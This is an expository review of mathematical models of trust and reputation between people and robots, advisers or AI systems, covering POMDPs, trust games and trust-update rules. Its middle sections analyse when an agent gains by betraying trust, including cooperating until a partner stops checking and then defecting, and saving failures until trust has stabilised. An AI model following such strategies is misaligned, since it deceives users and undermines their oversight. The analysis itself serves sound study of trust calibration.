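# Trust and reputation as hidden states in models of repeated interaction between people and agents

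## Trust as a hidden state: the basic ideas

People who deal repeatedly with the same agent, such as a colleague, a shop or a machine, keep adjusting how much they trust it, and their trust affects what the agent can achieve with them next. Researchers in robotics, economics and machine learning have built mathematical models of this loop. Many treat trust as a hidden state, a quantity that affects what happens next but that nobody can observe directly.

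*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that clears a table together with a person. The robot could handle everything on the table, including a wine glass, but people new to it stopped the arm when it moved towards the glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. The team did worse as a result. If the robot had begun with the plastic bottles, which a nervous partner will let it carry because a dropped bottle does no harm, the same person might then have let it take the glass. The robot's best next move therefore depends on how much the person trusts it, and its earlier moves affect that trust.

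### Trust, reliance and reputation

Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of why people use or reject automated systems, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and exposed to loss. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on, following advice, or letting a robot arm continue. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

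People can rely on a person or system without trusting it much, or trust it without relying on it much. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, describe an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming the employee. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students gave their instructors more credit than an AI system but still turned to the AI more, because social barriers kept them away from the instructors. The interviews show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

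This matters because an agent can usually observe only reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a chatbot log shows what users typed next but leaves their private beliefs largely unobserved. Researchers often use questionnaires to ask people about their trust, but a robot clearing a table can't stop at each object to ask for a rating, so it has to infer trust from what the person does. If it watched the employee with the powerful manager, it would infer far too much trust.

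Whether more trust is good depends on what the agent can do. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the agent's actual capabilities. The wine-glass case is an example of too little trust. They illustrate too much trust with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

An agent's reputation is what others believe, based on its past conduct, about the kind of agent it is. It can exist before they have any direct dealings with the agent. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the things that set a person's initial trust. In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) contrast a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform with a special deal at an established jeweller. In game theory, a reputation is a probability distribution over the agent's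 possible types, for example a 30 per cent chance that a seller is the honest type.

Economists don't all use "trust" and "reputation" this way. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, uses "trust" when people expect an agent to *do* something and "reputation" when they believe it to *be* something. In his sense, then, people can trust an agent without being uncertain about its character.

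### Choosing actions when part of the state is hidden

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate payoff. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Once those are known, the past adds nothing. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that maximises

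$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

the expected sum of all future rewards $r_t$, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value, and at 0.99 for about 90 per cent, so a $\gamma$ near 1 describes a patient agent. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, mention another reading, which suits relationships well: $1-\gamma$ is the chance, at each step, that the interaction ends.

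In an MDP the agent always knows the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops that assumption. The agent receives only an observation $o$, whose probability $O(s',a,o)$ depends on the action $a$ and on the state $s'$ that the action led to. It copes by keeping a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revises the belief after each step:

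$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition probabilities $T$. The factor $O$ then raises the weight of states that made the observation likely and lowers the rest. The denominator rescales the results so the probabilities add to 1.

The following example applies this to trust, using invented numbers. A robot starts with even odds that its partner's trust is high or low. A person with high trust would stop it from lifting the wine glass 10 per cent of the time, and a person with low trust 70 per cent. The example assumes that trust doesn't change during the step. If the robot reaches for the glass and the person stops it, its probability that trust is high falls from 0.5 to $0.05/(0.05+0.35)$, or 0.125. The robot learns little about trust from an easy task, such as moving a plastic bottle, because nearly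 everyone permits it. If high-trust partners let it move the bottle 95 per cent of the time and low-trust partners 90 per cent, and the person doesn't intervene, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gain information, since in general every action does both. They also note that a properly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the past, so an agent that has it would gain nothing from reviewing the full record of actions and observations.

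### Putting trust into the state

An MDP of the table alone would record which objects remain and nothing else. That won't do, because the person's choices depend on what the robot did earlier. Chen and colleagues start from the most general case, in which the person's policy is

$$\pi^{H}(a^{H}_t \mid x_t, a^{R}_t, h_t),$$

the probability of each human action $a^H_t$ given the state of the table $x_t$, the robot's current move $a^R_t$ and the whole history $h_t$ of their dealings. The trouble is the size of $h_t$. If each round can end with the robot succeeding, the robot failing or the person stepping in, ten rounds already allow 59,049 different sequences of outcomes.

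They replace the history $h_t$ with a single number $\theta_t$, the person's trust, and assume that the history influences the person only through this trust. The full state $(x,\theta)$ then consists of the world state $x$ and the trust $\theta$. The robot sees $x$ but not $\theta$, so it holds a belief about $\theta$ and revises it as described above.

Two rules complete the model. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, call them the trust dynamics model, which specifies how trust changes after each interaction, and the trust-behaviour model, which turns a level of trust into probabilities of the person's actions. Together they give every robot action a second effect. If the robot could observe trust, the best value it could obtain from a state would satisfy

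$$V(x,\theta)=\max_{a^{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma V(x',\theta')\,\right].$$

The action earns $r$ now and changes the table from $x$ to $x'$, as in any MDP. It also moves trust from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and the new level carries over into every later round. A planner that maximises this sum will give up some reward today for a better $\theta'$ whenever the later gain is large enough, and will otherwise accept a loss of trust for more reward now. The designer doesn't have to program either behaviour. Lower trust can be better if the robot is likely to drop the glass, because a partner who trusts it less will step in.

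A single level of trust can lose important information about the past, and Chen and colleagues themselves call trust a compact approximation of the history. Guo and colleagues instead keep running totals of good and bad experiences, and take the expected level of trust to be the share that are good. If good and bad experiences have equal weight, a person with 9 good experiences and 1 bad has the same level, 0.9, as a person with 90 good and 10 bad. After one more bad experience, the first person's level drops to 0.82 and the second's to 0.89. This difference can be predicted from the two totals but not from the level alone.

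*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust as either high or low. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) models a robot car changing lanes around a human driver. It uses two hidden variables, a short-term strategy that changes quickly and a long-term belief that changes slowly. A more detailed hidden state fits people's behaviour better but makes planning harder.

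### The trust game and the repeated game

Economists and psychologists mostly study trust with a simpler set-up, the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. As *Aging and wisdom* describes it, an investor and a trustee each start with \$10. The investor sends an amount $x$, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns an amount $y$, which may be nothing. The investor ends with $10-x+y$ and the trustee with $10+3x-y$. If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns \$20, both end with \$20. If the trustee returns nothing, the investor ends with \$0 and the trustee with \$40.

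A purely selfish trustee who plays once keeps everything. An investor who foresees this sends nothing, and both stay at \$10. Experiments do not support this prediction. The amount sent is strictly a measure of reliance. It is evidence of trust, but a generous or reckless investor might send just as much without trusting the trustee.

Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, work out what an investor should do when the trustee follows fixed odds. Suppose the money sent is multiplied by $K$, and the trustee returns a fraction $\alpha$ of the result with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Each dollar sent brings back $\alpha p K$ dollars on average, so the investor should send everything if $\alpha p K$ is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. If the money is tripled, a trustee who returns half of it half of the time gives back an average of 0.75 dollars per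 dollar sent, so the investor should send nothing. A trustee who returns all of it half of the time gives back 1.5, so the investor should send everything. In this model, the trustee has no stake in whether the investor comes back.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same basic game, called the stage game, round after round. Each player can respond to what happened before and cares about the discounted sum of payoffs, so each has a stake in how the others will respond to their current move. In *It takes two*, adolescents played ten rounds of the trust game with the same anonymous classmate, and the investor received a fresh 20 units each round.

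Cabral gives a simple version with a seller and a buyer. The buyer pays 1 before learning whether the product works, and making one that works costs the seller $e$, which is less than 1. A seller who cheats collects 1 today and nothing afterwards, because the buyer stops paying. An honest seller earns $1-e$ in every period, worth $(1-e)/(1-\delta)$ in total, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. Honesty is more profitable than cheating as long as $\delta$ exceeds $e$. The argument needs an open-ended future. If both sides know which round is the last, the seller will cheat in it, and the buyer, expecting this, won't pay. The seller then has no reason to be honest in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

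### A fixed rule or a rational belief

In most robotics models, a fixed rule raises trust by a certain amount when the robot succeeds and lowers it by a certain amount when the robot fails. The person in the model never considers why the robot chose the bottles first. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, since human and robot share the same measure of success. That seems fair for clearing a table. It is much less safe when an agent's interests differ from the user's, because an agent that knows the rule can look for the easiest way to raise trust.

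Mailath and Samuelson distinguish two uses of the word "reputation" in game theory. In the looser use, it only describes an equilibrium in which nothing is hidden, such as one where Cabral's seller stays honest because cheating would lose customers. In the stricter use, the observer is unsure of the agent's type and updates a probability over types by Bayes' rule. Some possible types always play one fixed strategy, whatever their incentives. The observer also knows that an ordinary, self-interested agent has reason to look good. If an honest seller and a schemer would both deliver good work today, the delivery doesn't help the observer tell them apart, so the seller's reputation doesn't change, whereas under a fixed rule the same delivery would have raised trust.

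The traditions also differ in who is uncertain and about what. In a trust POMDP, the robot is uncertain about the person's trust. In a reputation model, the person is uncertain about the agent, while the agent can often compute the person's belief exactly from the public record and the equilibrium strategies.

### What people trust an agent for

Mayer and colleagues distinguish three grounds of trust. Ability is competence in some domain. Benevolence is the agent's wish to do good to the person, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the agent's adherence to principles that the person accepts. An agent can have some of these qualities without the others, which the paper illustrates with a would-be mentor. A skilled and scrupulous manager may have no attachment to a junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works could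 harm the employee's career. Lee and See adapt the scheme to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it).

Most robotics models of trust cover only ability, as Chen and colleagues say. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, for example, ties trust directly to the person's belief that the robot can complete the task. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) provides some support for this choice. In its experiment with a conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that predicted whether people relied on it, although the evidence is weak (p = .040). Reputation models in economics tend to focus on willingness instead. In Cabral's model, buyers know that the seller can make a working product but not whether the seller will make the effort to do so.

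A model of trust that covers only an agent's ability leaves out its motives. This omission matters most when the agent might gain from a person's trust at that person's expense. Lee and See report that trust based on an understanding of an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliable performance. If a robot drops a wine glass, an ability-only model lowers trust by the same amount whether the robot was clumsy or did it on purpose, because the model records only the failure.

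## When betraying trust pays: a two-state model

A two-state model with invented payoffs illustrates when an agent that understands a person's trust will abuse it. In each period, a client either trusts or distrusts a financial adviser. While the client trusts the adviser, the adviser can honour that trust by recommending the fund that suits the client, which pays the adviser $h$, or betray it by recommending a fund with a higher commission, which pays $b > h$.

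The client detects a betrayal with probability $q$ and, if so, becomes distrusting from the next period. A distrusting client buys nothing, so the adviser earns 0. After each period of distrust, the client starts trusting again with probability $r$. The adviser's discount factor is $g$. We assume the adviser can see which state the client is in, which keeps the algebra short and makes this an MDP rather than a POMDP.

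### Honesty and betrayal compared

The adviser has a choice only when the client is trusting. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a theorem that if an MDP has an optimal policy, it has one that always picks the same action in the same state. So we need to compare only two policies, always honouring trust and always betraying it.

Always honouring earns $h$ in every period, which is worth

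$$V_{\text{honour}}=\frac{h}{1-g}.$$

For always betraying, let $V_T$ be the value when the client trusts and $V_D$ the value when the client does not. Then

$$V_T=b+g\left[(1-q)V_T+qV_D\right],\qquad V_D=g\left[rV_T+(1-r)V_D\right].$$

The second equation gives $V_D=\frac{gr}{1-g(1-r)}V_T$. Putting this into the first and solving for $V_T$ gives

$$V_{\text{betray}}=\frac{b}{(1-g)\left(1+\dfrac{gq}{1-g(1-r)}\right)}.$$

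Honouring is therefore optimal exactly when

$$\frac{b-h}{h}\;\le\;\frac{gq}{1-g(1-r)}.$$

The left side is the temptation, the extra gain from a betrayal as a multiple of the honest payoff $h$. The right side is the deterrent, the expected loss from a betrayal, also as a multiple of $h$. The average discounted length of a spell of distrust is $1/(1-g(1-r))$ periods. This is multiplied by $g$ because the spell begins one period after the betrayal, and by $q$ because it begins only if the client notices. The same inequality applies to an adviser who plans to betray once and then stay honest.

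If $b=2h$, the temptation is 1. With $g=0.9$, always honouring is worth $10h$ whatever the client is like, and the value of always betraying varies widely:

| Detection $q$ | Return of trust $r$ | Deterrent | Value of always betraying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | $2h$ | honour |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.64 | $7.6h$ | honour |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 | $7.1h$ | honour |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | $15.1h$ | betray |

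When detection is certain and distrust permanent ($q=1$, $r=0$), the condition reduces to $g\ge(b-h)/b$. Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014) derive this threshold in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust* for a repeated trust game in which the person never trusts again after one abuse. Cabral's condition for an honest seller is the same inequality with $b=1$ and $h=1-e$.

### Patience

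A higher $g$ strengthens the deterrent because the losses from betrayal all come in future periods. If $b=2h$, detection is certain, and distrust is permanent, an adviser stays honest when $g$ is at least 0.5.

If the client forgives, though, more patience strengthens the deterrent only up to a limit of $q/r$, which it approaches as $g$ approaches 1. In the last row of the table that limit is 0.4, well below the temptation of 1, so even a perfectly patient adviser would betray. An adviser who always betrays this client still has the client's trust about 71 per cent of the time and earns $2h$ in each of those periods, which gives a long-run average of $1.43h$ per period, compared with $h$ for honesty.

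Impatience can also lead a system to neglect trust without betraying anyone. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system that advises construction workers to take breaks. Each worker follows the advice with a probability equal to the worker's trust. The paper compares a planner that looks two steps ahead with a system trained by reinforcement learning on long-run results. The difference was clearest for workers whose trust changes a lot after each experience. The two-step planner held back its recommendations to these workers because breaks reduced productivity, the near-term health gain was small, and it gave too little weight to what trust would make possible later. The long-run system built their trust gradually.

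The inequality describes the best policy, which a learning agent may fail to find. In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two simulated learners take turns as investor and trustee, with payoffs that happen to match $b=2h$: the trustee keeps 1.5 after honouring trust and 3 after betraying it. Trust and honest returns became dominant only when the learners had a high discount factor and a low learning rate, so that new experience overwrote old experience slowly. In the two-state model, a longer future can only strengthen the case for honouring trust, but language models fit this prediction less neatly. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the chance that a repeated trust game would continue after each round from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models scored best at about 0.925, where cooperation was also near its peak, and even longer games helped some models and hurt others.

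### Detection

The deterrent is proportional to $q$, the chance that a betrayal leads to distrust. A client who notices every betrayal but excuses half of them has a $q$ of 0.5. With $g=0.9$ and $b=2h$, keeping the adviser honest requires a $q$ of at least 0.11 if the client never forgives, and at least 0.61 if a client who has lost trust returns with probability 0.5 each period.

A fixed $q$ leaves out the fact that people check less on those they trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring and studies a strategy that exploits it by cooperating until its partner has seen enough good behaviour to stop checking every round, and then defecting. The same thing happens in the two-state model if the client catches every betrayal for the first three trusting periods, then only one in five, and starts again from full vigilance after any spell of distrust.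 With $r=0.5$, the adviser's best policy is to be honest for three periods and betray from then on, which is worth about $12.8h$, against $10h$ for permanent honesty. The client is right to record the adviser's early honesty as genuine, but can infer little from it about what the adviser will do next.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition of trust to users and developers of AI systems. Users choose how often to pay for a check, developers choose whether to bear the extra cost of a safe system, and both drift towards choices that have earned them high payoffs. If users never check, the developer of an unsafe system loses only the fine that regulators impose, but if they check and leave, it collects its revenue once instead of in every round. Safe systems became widely adopted when the fine exceeded the extra cost of safety and checking was cheap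 enough for users to keep doing it at least occasionally. The population is stylised, but the result agrees with the inequality on the main point, which is that if a person stops checking altogether, $q$ is zero and no amount of patience on the other side helps.

Detection also deters betrayal more when people share information. Raub and colleagues add a second person who deals with the same agent. If the two don't share information, an agent that betrays one of them loses only that person, and at $b=2h$ it needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to stay honest. If they do, it loses both, and 1/3 is enough. An agent with a discount factor of 0.4 therefore gets no trust from two people who don't share information, since each can work out that it would cheat. It would pay up to about $3.3h$ to put them in touch, because they will trust it once they can punish it more easily.

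### Forgiveness and temptation

Forgiveness weakens the deterrent to betrayal. At $q=1$, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the deterrent from 9 to 1.64. At $r=1$, the client comes back after sitting out a single period. The deterrent is then only 0.9, so an adviser with $b=2h$ betrays even though the client catches every betrayal.

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models the same problem in the labour market. A worker can work or shirk. Employers catch and fire shirkers at some rate, which corresponds to $q$, and unemployed workers find new jobs at some rate, which corresponds to $r$. If fired workers could find equally good jobs at once, they would lose nothing by being fired, and everyone would shirk. When there is no unemployment pay, the condition for honest work has the same form as the one above: the cost of effort, divided by the wage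 net of that cost, must not exceed the detection rate divided by the sum of the job-finding rate, the rate at which workers leave for other reasons, and the interest rate. A higher leaving rate has the same effect as impatience because, as Shapiro and Stiglitz remark, someone who will have to leave the firm anyway might as well cheat it.

This result doesn't imply that people should never forgive, because the client in the model never mistakes honesty for betrayal. If such mistakes were possible, a client with $r=0$ would sooner or later cut off an honest adviser for good. Raub and colleagues also note that a person may well resume trusting after a long enough punishment. They study permanent distrust because it is the harshest response available, so if it can't keep the agent honest, no milder response will.

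The other party can sometimes change the size of the temptation. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, employers do this by paying more. A higher wage raises the payoffs from working and shirking by the same amount, so $b-h$ stays the same while $h$ grows, and the ratio falls. With the weak detection and quick forgiveness of the table's last row, honesty becomes the better choice once $h$ is a little over three times $b-h$. Acemoglu's (2024) lecture notes on these models, *Efficiency Wages*, describe evidence from a car manufacturer that paid the same wage at all its plants. Plants where that wage was high by local standards dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons, as the theory predicts, though they may also have attracted more diligent workers.

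### A known last round

So far the relationship has had no fixed end. Suppose now that it lasts a set number of rounds and that the client's trust still follows the mechanical rule. In the last round there is nothing left to protect, so the adviser betrays and takes $b$. In the next-to-last round, honouring is worth $h+gb$. Betraying is worth $b+g(1-q)b$, because the adviser can collect the final $b$ only if the client missed the first betrayal. The adviser honours if

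$$gqb\ge b-h.$$

With $b=2h$ and $g=0.9$, this requires $q$ to be at least 0.56. Working backwards in the same way gives the whole plan. Against a client with $q=1$ and $r=0.5$, the adviser is honest in every round but the last. Against a client with $q=0.2$ and $r=0$, the adviser would always be honest in an open-ended relationship. If the relationship has a fixed end, the adviser betrays the client in each of the final five rounds, stopping only if caught. Weak detection makes this dishonest period longer because a betrayal near the end puts little at risk.

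A client who foresees this won't buy in the last round, which removes the final $b$ that kept the adviser honest in the round before. Trust then unravels back to the first round, as it does between Cabral's buyer and seller. Over ten rounds with $q=1$, $r=0.5$ and $g=0.9$, the adviser earns about $6.9h$ from the mechanical client and nothing from the one with foresight. By not buying, the client with foresight avoids the one bad recommendation the mechanical client gets, but also misses the nine honest ones.

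The argument is valid, but people don't behave as it predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people playing a long repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length act much as they do when the length is open, except in the final few rounds. The problem seems to be how much the argument assumes players know. Each must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also keep expecting betrayal at the next move, even after a long run of cooperation that rational players should never have produced. Cooperation can survive until near the end if these assumptions are loosened slightly, so that players don't care about very small differences in their total payoff, have too little memory to count down to the last round, or are a little unsure what type of player the other is.

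Some philosophers have extended the argument to relationships that look open-ended. A shopkeeper and a customer can't make more than $10^{12}$ transactions in their lives, so it seems that they too have a last round to reason back from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that knowing an upper limit isn't enough. The two would have to know already the exact date after which they will never deal again, or at least the date after which further dealings become too unlikely to be worth protecting. Few people know such a date for their shopkeeper, but an agent on a fixed-term contract with a published end date does.

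### The person's losses

The inequality leaves out how much betrayal harms the client. An adviser with $q=0.2$ and $r=0.5$ cheats whether the bad fund costs the client ten dollars or their life savings, unless the larger loss makes the client more likely to notice or slower to forgive. Raub and colleagues note that their own condition also depends only on the trustee's incentives, and they call this problematic. In experiments, people place trust more readily when they have less to lose, perhaps because they expect trustees to care about the harm they do.

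In the two-state model, the client's welfare matters to the adviser only through its effect on the adviser's later earnings, so an adviser who is honest with a watchful client has the same aims as one who cheats a careless client. For the client's loss to count directly, the adviser's payoff would have to include it. In the table's last row, deducting $0.7h$ from $b$ for the harm done would be enough to make honesty the better choice.

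## How trust rises and falls, and how an agent can infer it

In the two-state model, a client's trust is either on or off, and the adviser can see which. Real trust changes by degrees, and the agent has to infer it. How trust changes determines how much a failure harms the agent, and therefore whether the agent would benefit from failing deliberately.

### ARMAV and OPTIMo

Lee and Moray derived such a rule in 1992 from an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, whose operators could leave the controllers on automatic or take over by hand. Their model, ARMAV (short for autoregressive moving average vector), computes present trust from trust at the previous moment, task performance, and whether the automation has failed. At its core it has the form

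$$\theta_t=\phi\,\theta_{t-1}+u\,P_t-v\,F_t+\text{noise},$$

where $\theta$ is trust, $P$ is performance, and $F$ is 1 when a fault occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.7 and a fault takes 10 points off trust. Other things equal, trust is still 7 points lower one trial later and about 5 points lower after two. Operators did react in this drawn-out way. In an experiment for the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the effects of a fault on trust lasted several trials.

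ARMAV works from the machine's record. OPTIMo, which Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced in 2015, also uses what the person does. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, sets it out as a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which, repeated at every time step. The model cuts an interaction into windows of a few seconds. In each window it first moves trust forward according to the robot's performance. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, write a rule of this type as

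$$\theta_t=w_1\theta_{t-1}+w_2c_{t-1}+w_3(c_{t-1}-c_{t-2})+\text{noise},$$

where $c_{t-1}$ is the latest outcome, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The last term lets a change in performance count separately from its level. Xu saw a need for this because several participants said their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable.

OPTIMo then corrects the estimate with any evidence from the person: taking over the controls, pressing a button to report that trust has risen or fallen, or giving a rating. The model is fitted separately to each person and outputs a probability distribution over that person's trust. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear rule with Gaussian noise to their table-clearing task.

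In Xu's data, the person's behaviour was a better guide to trust than the drone's failures. Twenty-one robotics researchers supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, a highway and a forest path, and rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. The ratings were strongly related to how often the person had taken over (F = 76.2) and only weakly to how often the drone's software had failed (F = 3.0, p = .08).

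### The Beta model

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) returned to predicting trust from the robot's record, partly so that a robot wouldn't have to keep asking people about their trust. Their model is the source of the running totals in the first section, $a$ for good experiences and $b$ for bad ones. It represents trust as a Beta distribution, a probability curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on $a$ and $b$, and uses the curve's mean, $\theta=a/(a+b)$, as the predicted trust. A success adds $w_s$ to $a$, and a failure adds $w_f$ to $b$.

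In the simulations of Guo and colleagues, a success adds 10 and a failure adds 20, and some runs start at $a=100$ and $b=50$. Trust then starts at 100/150, or 0.667. One success raises it to 110/160, or 0.688, and one failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.588. In general, with $D=a+b$,

$$\text{rise after a success}=(1-\theta)\frac{w_s}{D+w_s},\qquad \text{fall after a failure}=\theta\,\frac{w_f}{D+w_f}.$$

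The same weights give very different results for people with different histories:

| Totals $(a, b)$ | Trust | After a success | After a failure | Successes needed to undo the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 50) | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.588 | 4 |
| (1000, 500) | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.658 | 4 |
| (50, 100) | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.294 | 1 |
| (1100, 50) | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 44 |

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments: continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Continuity means that present trust depends on previous trust, as it does in ARMAV, and the running totals guarantee this.

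Negativity bias means that failures usually move trust more than successes. In the model, this depends partly on the weights and partly on the level of trust. The fall is proportional to $\theta$ and the rise to $1-\theta$, so at a trust of 0.667 a failure would lower trust about twice as much as a success would raise it, even if $w_s$ and $w_f$ were equal. The bias can reverse at low trust. With the weights above and totals that add up to 150, a success moves trust more than a failure when trust is below about 0.35. Guo and Yang cite experiments by Manzey and colleagues in which failures of automation affected trust more than successes did. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who worked with simulated drones, $w_f$ was generally larger than $w_s$.

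Stabilisation means that trust settles as experience accumulates, because each new outcome is a smaller share of the total. The first failure in the table costs 0.078, but the same failure costs only 0.009 when both totals are ten times as large. If the robot succeeds with constant probability $\rho$, trust approaches

$$\frac{\rho w_s}{\rho w_s+(1-\rho)w_f}.$$

If someone counts each failure double, their trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time, and at 0.67 for one that is right 80 per cent of the time. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, it settles below the robot's true reliability, and working with the robot for longer does not correct this.

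In the drone experiment, most people's trust varied at the start and then levelled off. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) cites similar evidence from interactions between people. In work by Lount and colleagues, a breach at the beginning of an interaction lowered trust more than a later one did.

Because trust stabilises, an agent has a reason to behave well early and save its failures for later. After a hundred straight successes from the starting point of (100, 50), a failure lowers trust by only 0.016, about a fifth of the drop it would have caused at the start. The agent would need 44 successes to undo that drop, but it may not need to, since trust is still at 0.94.

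This strategy depends on the update rule. One estimator tested in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) is a smoothed average of outcomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, it moves trust a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards 1 after a correct answer and towards −1 after a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore lowers trust $\tau$ by $\lambda(1+\tau)$, so at the same level of trust, an adviser with five hundred past answers loses as much as one with five. Another version weights each outcome by the AI's confidence, so confident mistakes lower trust the most.

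Guo and Yang's data favour an update rule under which trust stabilises. Their participants judged drones' threat alerts over 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Beta model's typical error was 0.072, against 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. Guo and Yang attribute part of this advantage to stabilisation. However, the comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. For a fair comparison, Guo and Yang gave all three models only the robot's performance, which left out the interventions that Xu had found very informative for OPTIMo. The Beta model also used participants' trust ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. With a rating every second trial, its error fell to 0.059, and with one every 25 trials, it rose to 0.085.

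Some people don't fit the rule. Guo and Yang describe oscillators, whose trust swings widely, and disbelievers, whose trust stays low whatever the drones do. An agent would gain little by trying to earn a disbeliever's trust with good performance. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) applied the Beta model to 130 people and again found three types of trust dynamics.

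### What makes people change their minds

People often leave their stated beliefs unchanged after an outcome, whereas each of these rules adjusts trust every time. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then stated their belief about the AI's future correctness on a scale from 0 to 100. That belief did not change in 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials.

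On average, the reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes (a slope of 0.494). Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, so the average mixes many trials with no change and fewer trials with a substantial one. Selecting trials with visible movement inflates the second slope, so it doesn't show that people update almost perfectly when they update at all. Biswas and colleagues also warn that an unchanged report doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since a person may round to a convenient number or not bother to report a small shift.

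If the beliefs themselves often don't change, a planner that uses a smooth rule will wrongly expect every small abuse to reduce trust slightly, when many would have no effect and an occasional one would reduce it a lot.

People were much more likely to change their reports after a surprising outcome. Biswas and colleagues measure surprise as the gap between the person's belief and the outcome. If someone gives the AI a 90 per cent chance of being right, the gap is 0.1 after a correct answer and 0.9 after an error. Increasing the gap from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a change by 3.8. Part of the negativity bias may therefore come from surprise rather than a special sensitivity to bad news, because people who expect success find failure more surprising. After adjusting for the gap, correct answers were still somewhat less likely than errors to change a report (odds ratio 0.88), but this could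 be because people with high beliefs had little room to raise them.

Participants who never changed their reports saw outcomes about as surprising as everyone else did, with an average gap of 0.443 against 0.446, so less surprise doesn't explain why their reports stayed the same. By the end of a task, their beliefs differed from the AI's true accuracy by an average of 0.295, compared with 0.211 for the others.

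People also compare an AI's accuracy with their own. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. Participants who learned the true outcomes gave the AI's next prediction less weight if moving towards its last one had made their result worse. An adviser can therefore lose a client's trust with a fairly accurate prediction if the client would have done better alone.

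Correcting an error may not restore the trust lost by making it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) studied advisers working alongside an AI assistant that stepped in proactively, reactively or not at all. Participants had less trust in advisers who made errors and were less willing to use them again. The way the assistant stepped in did not significantly change either effect.

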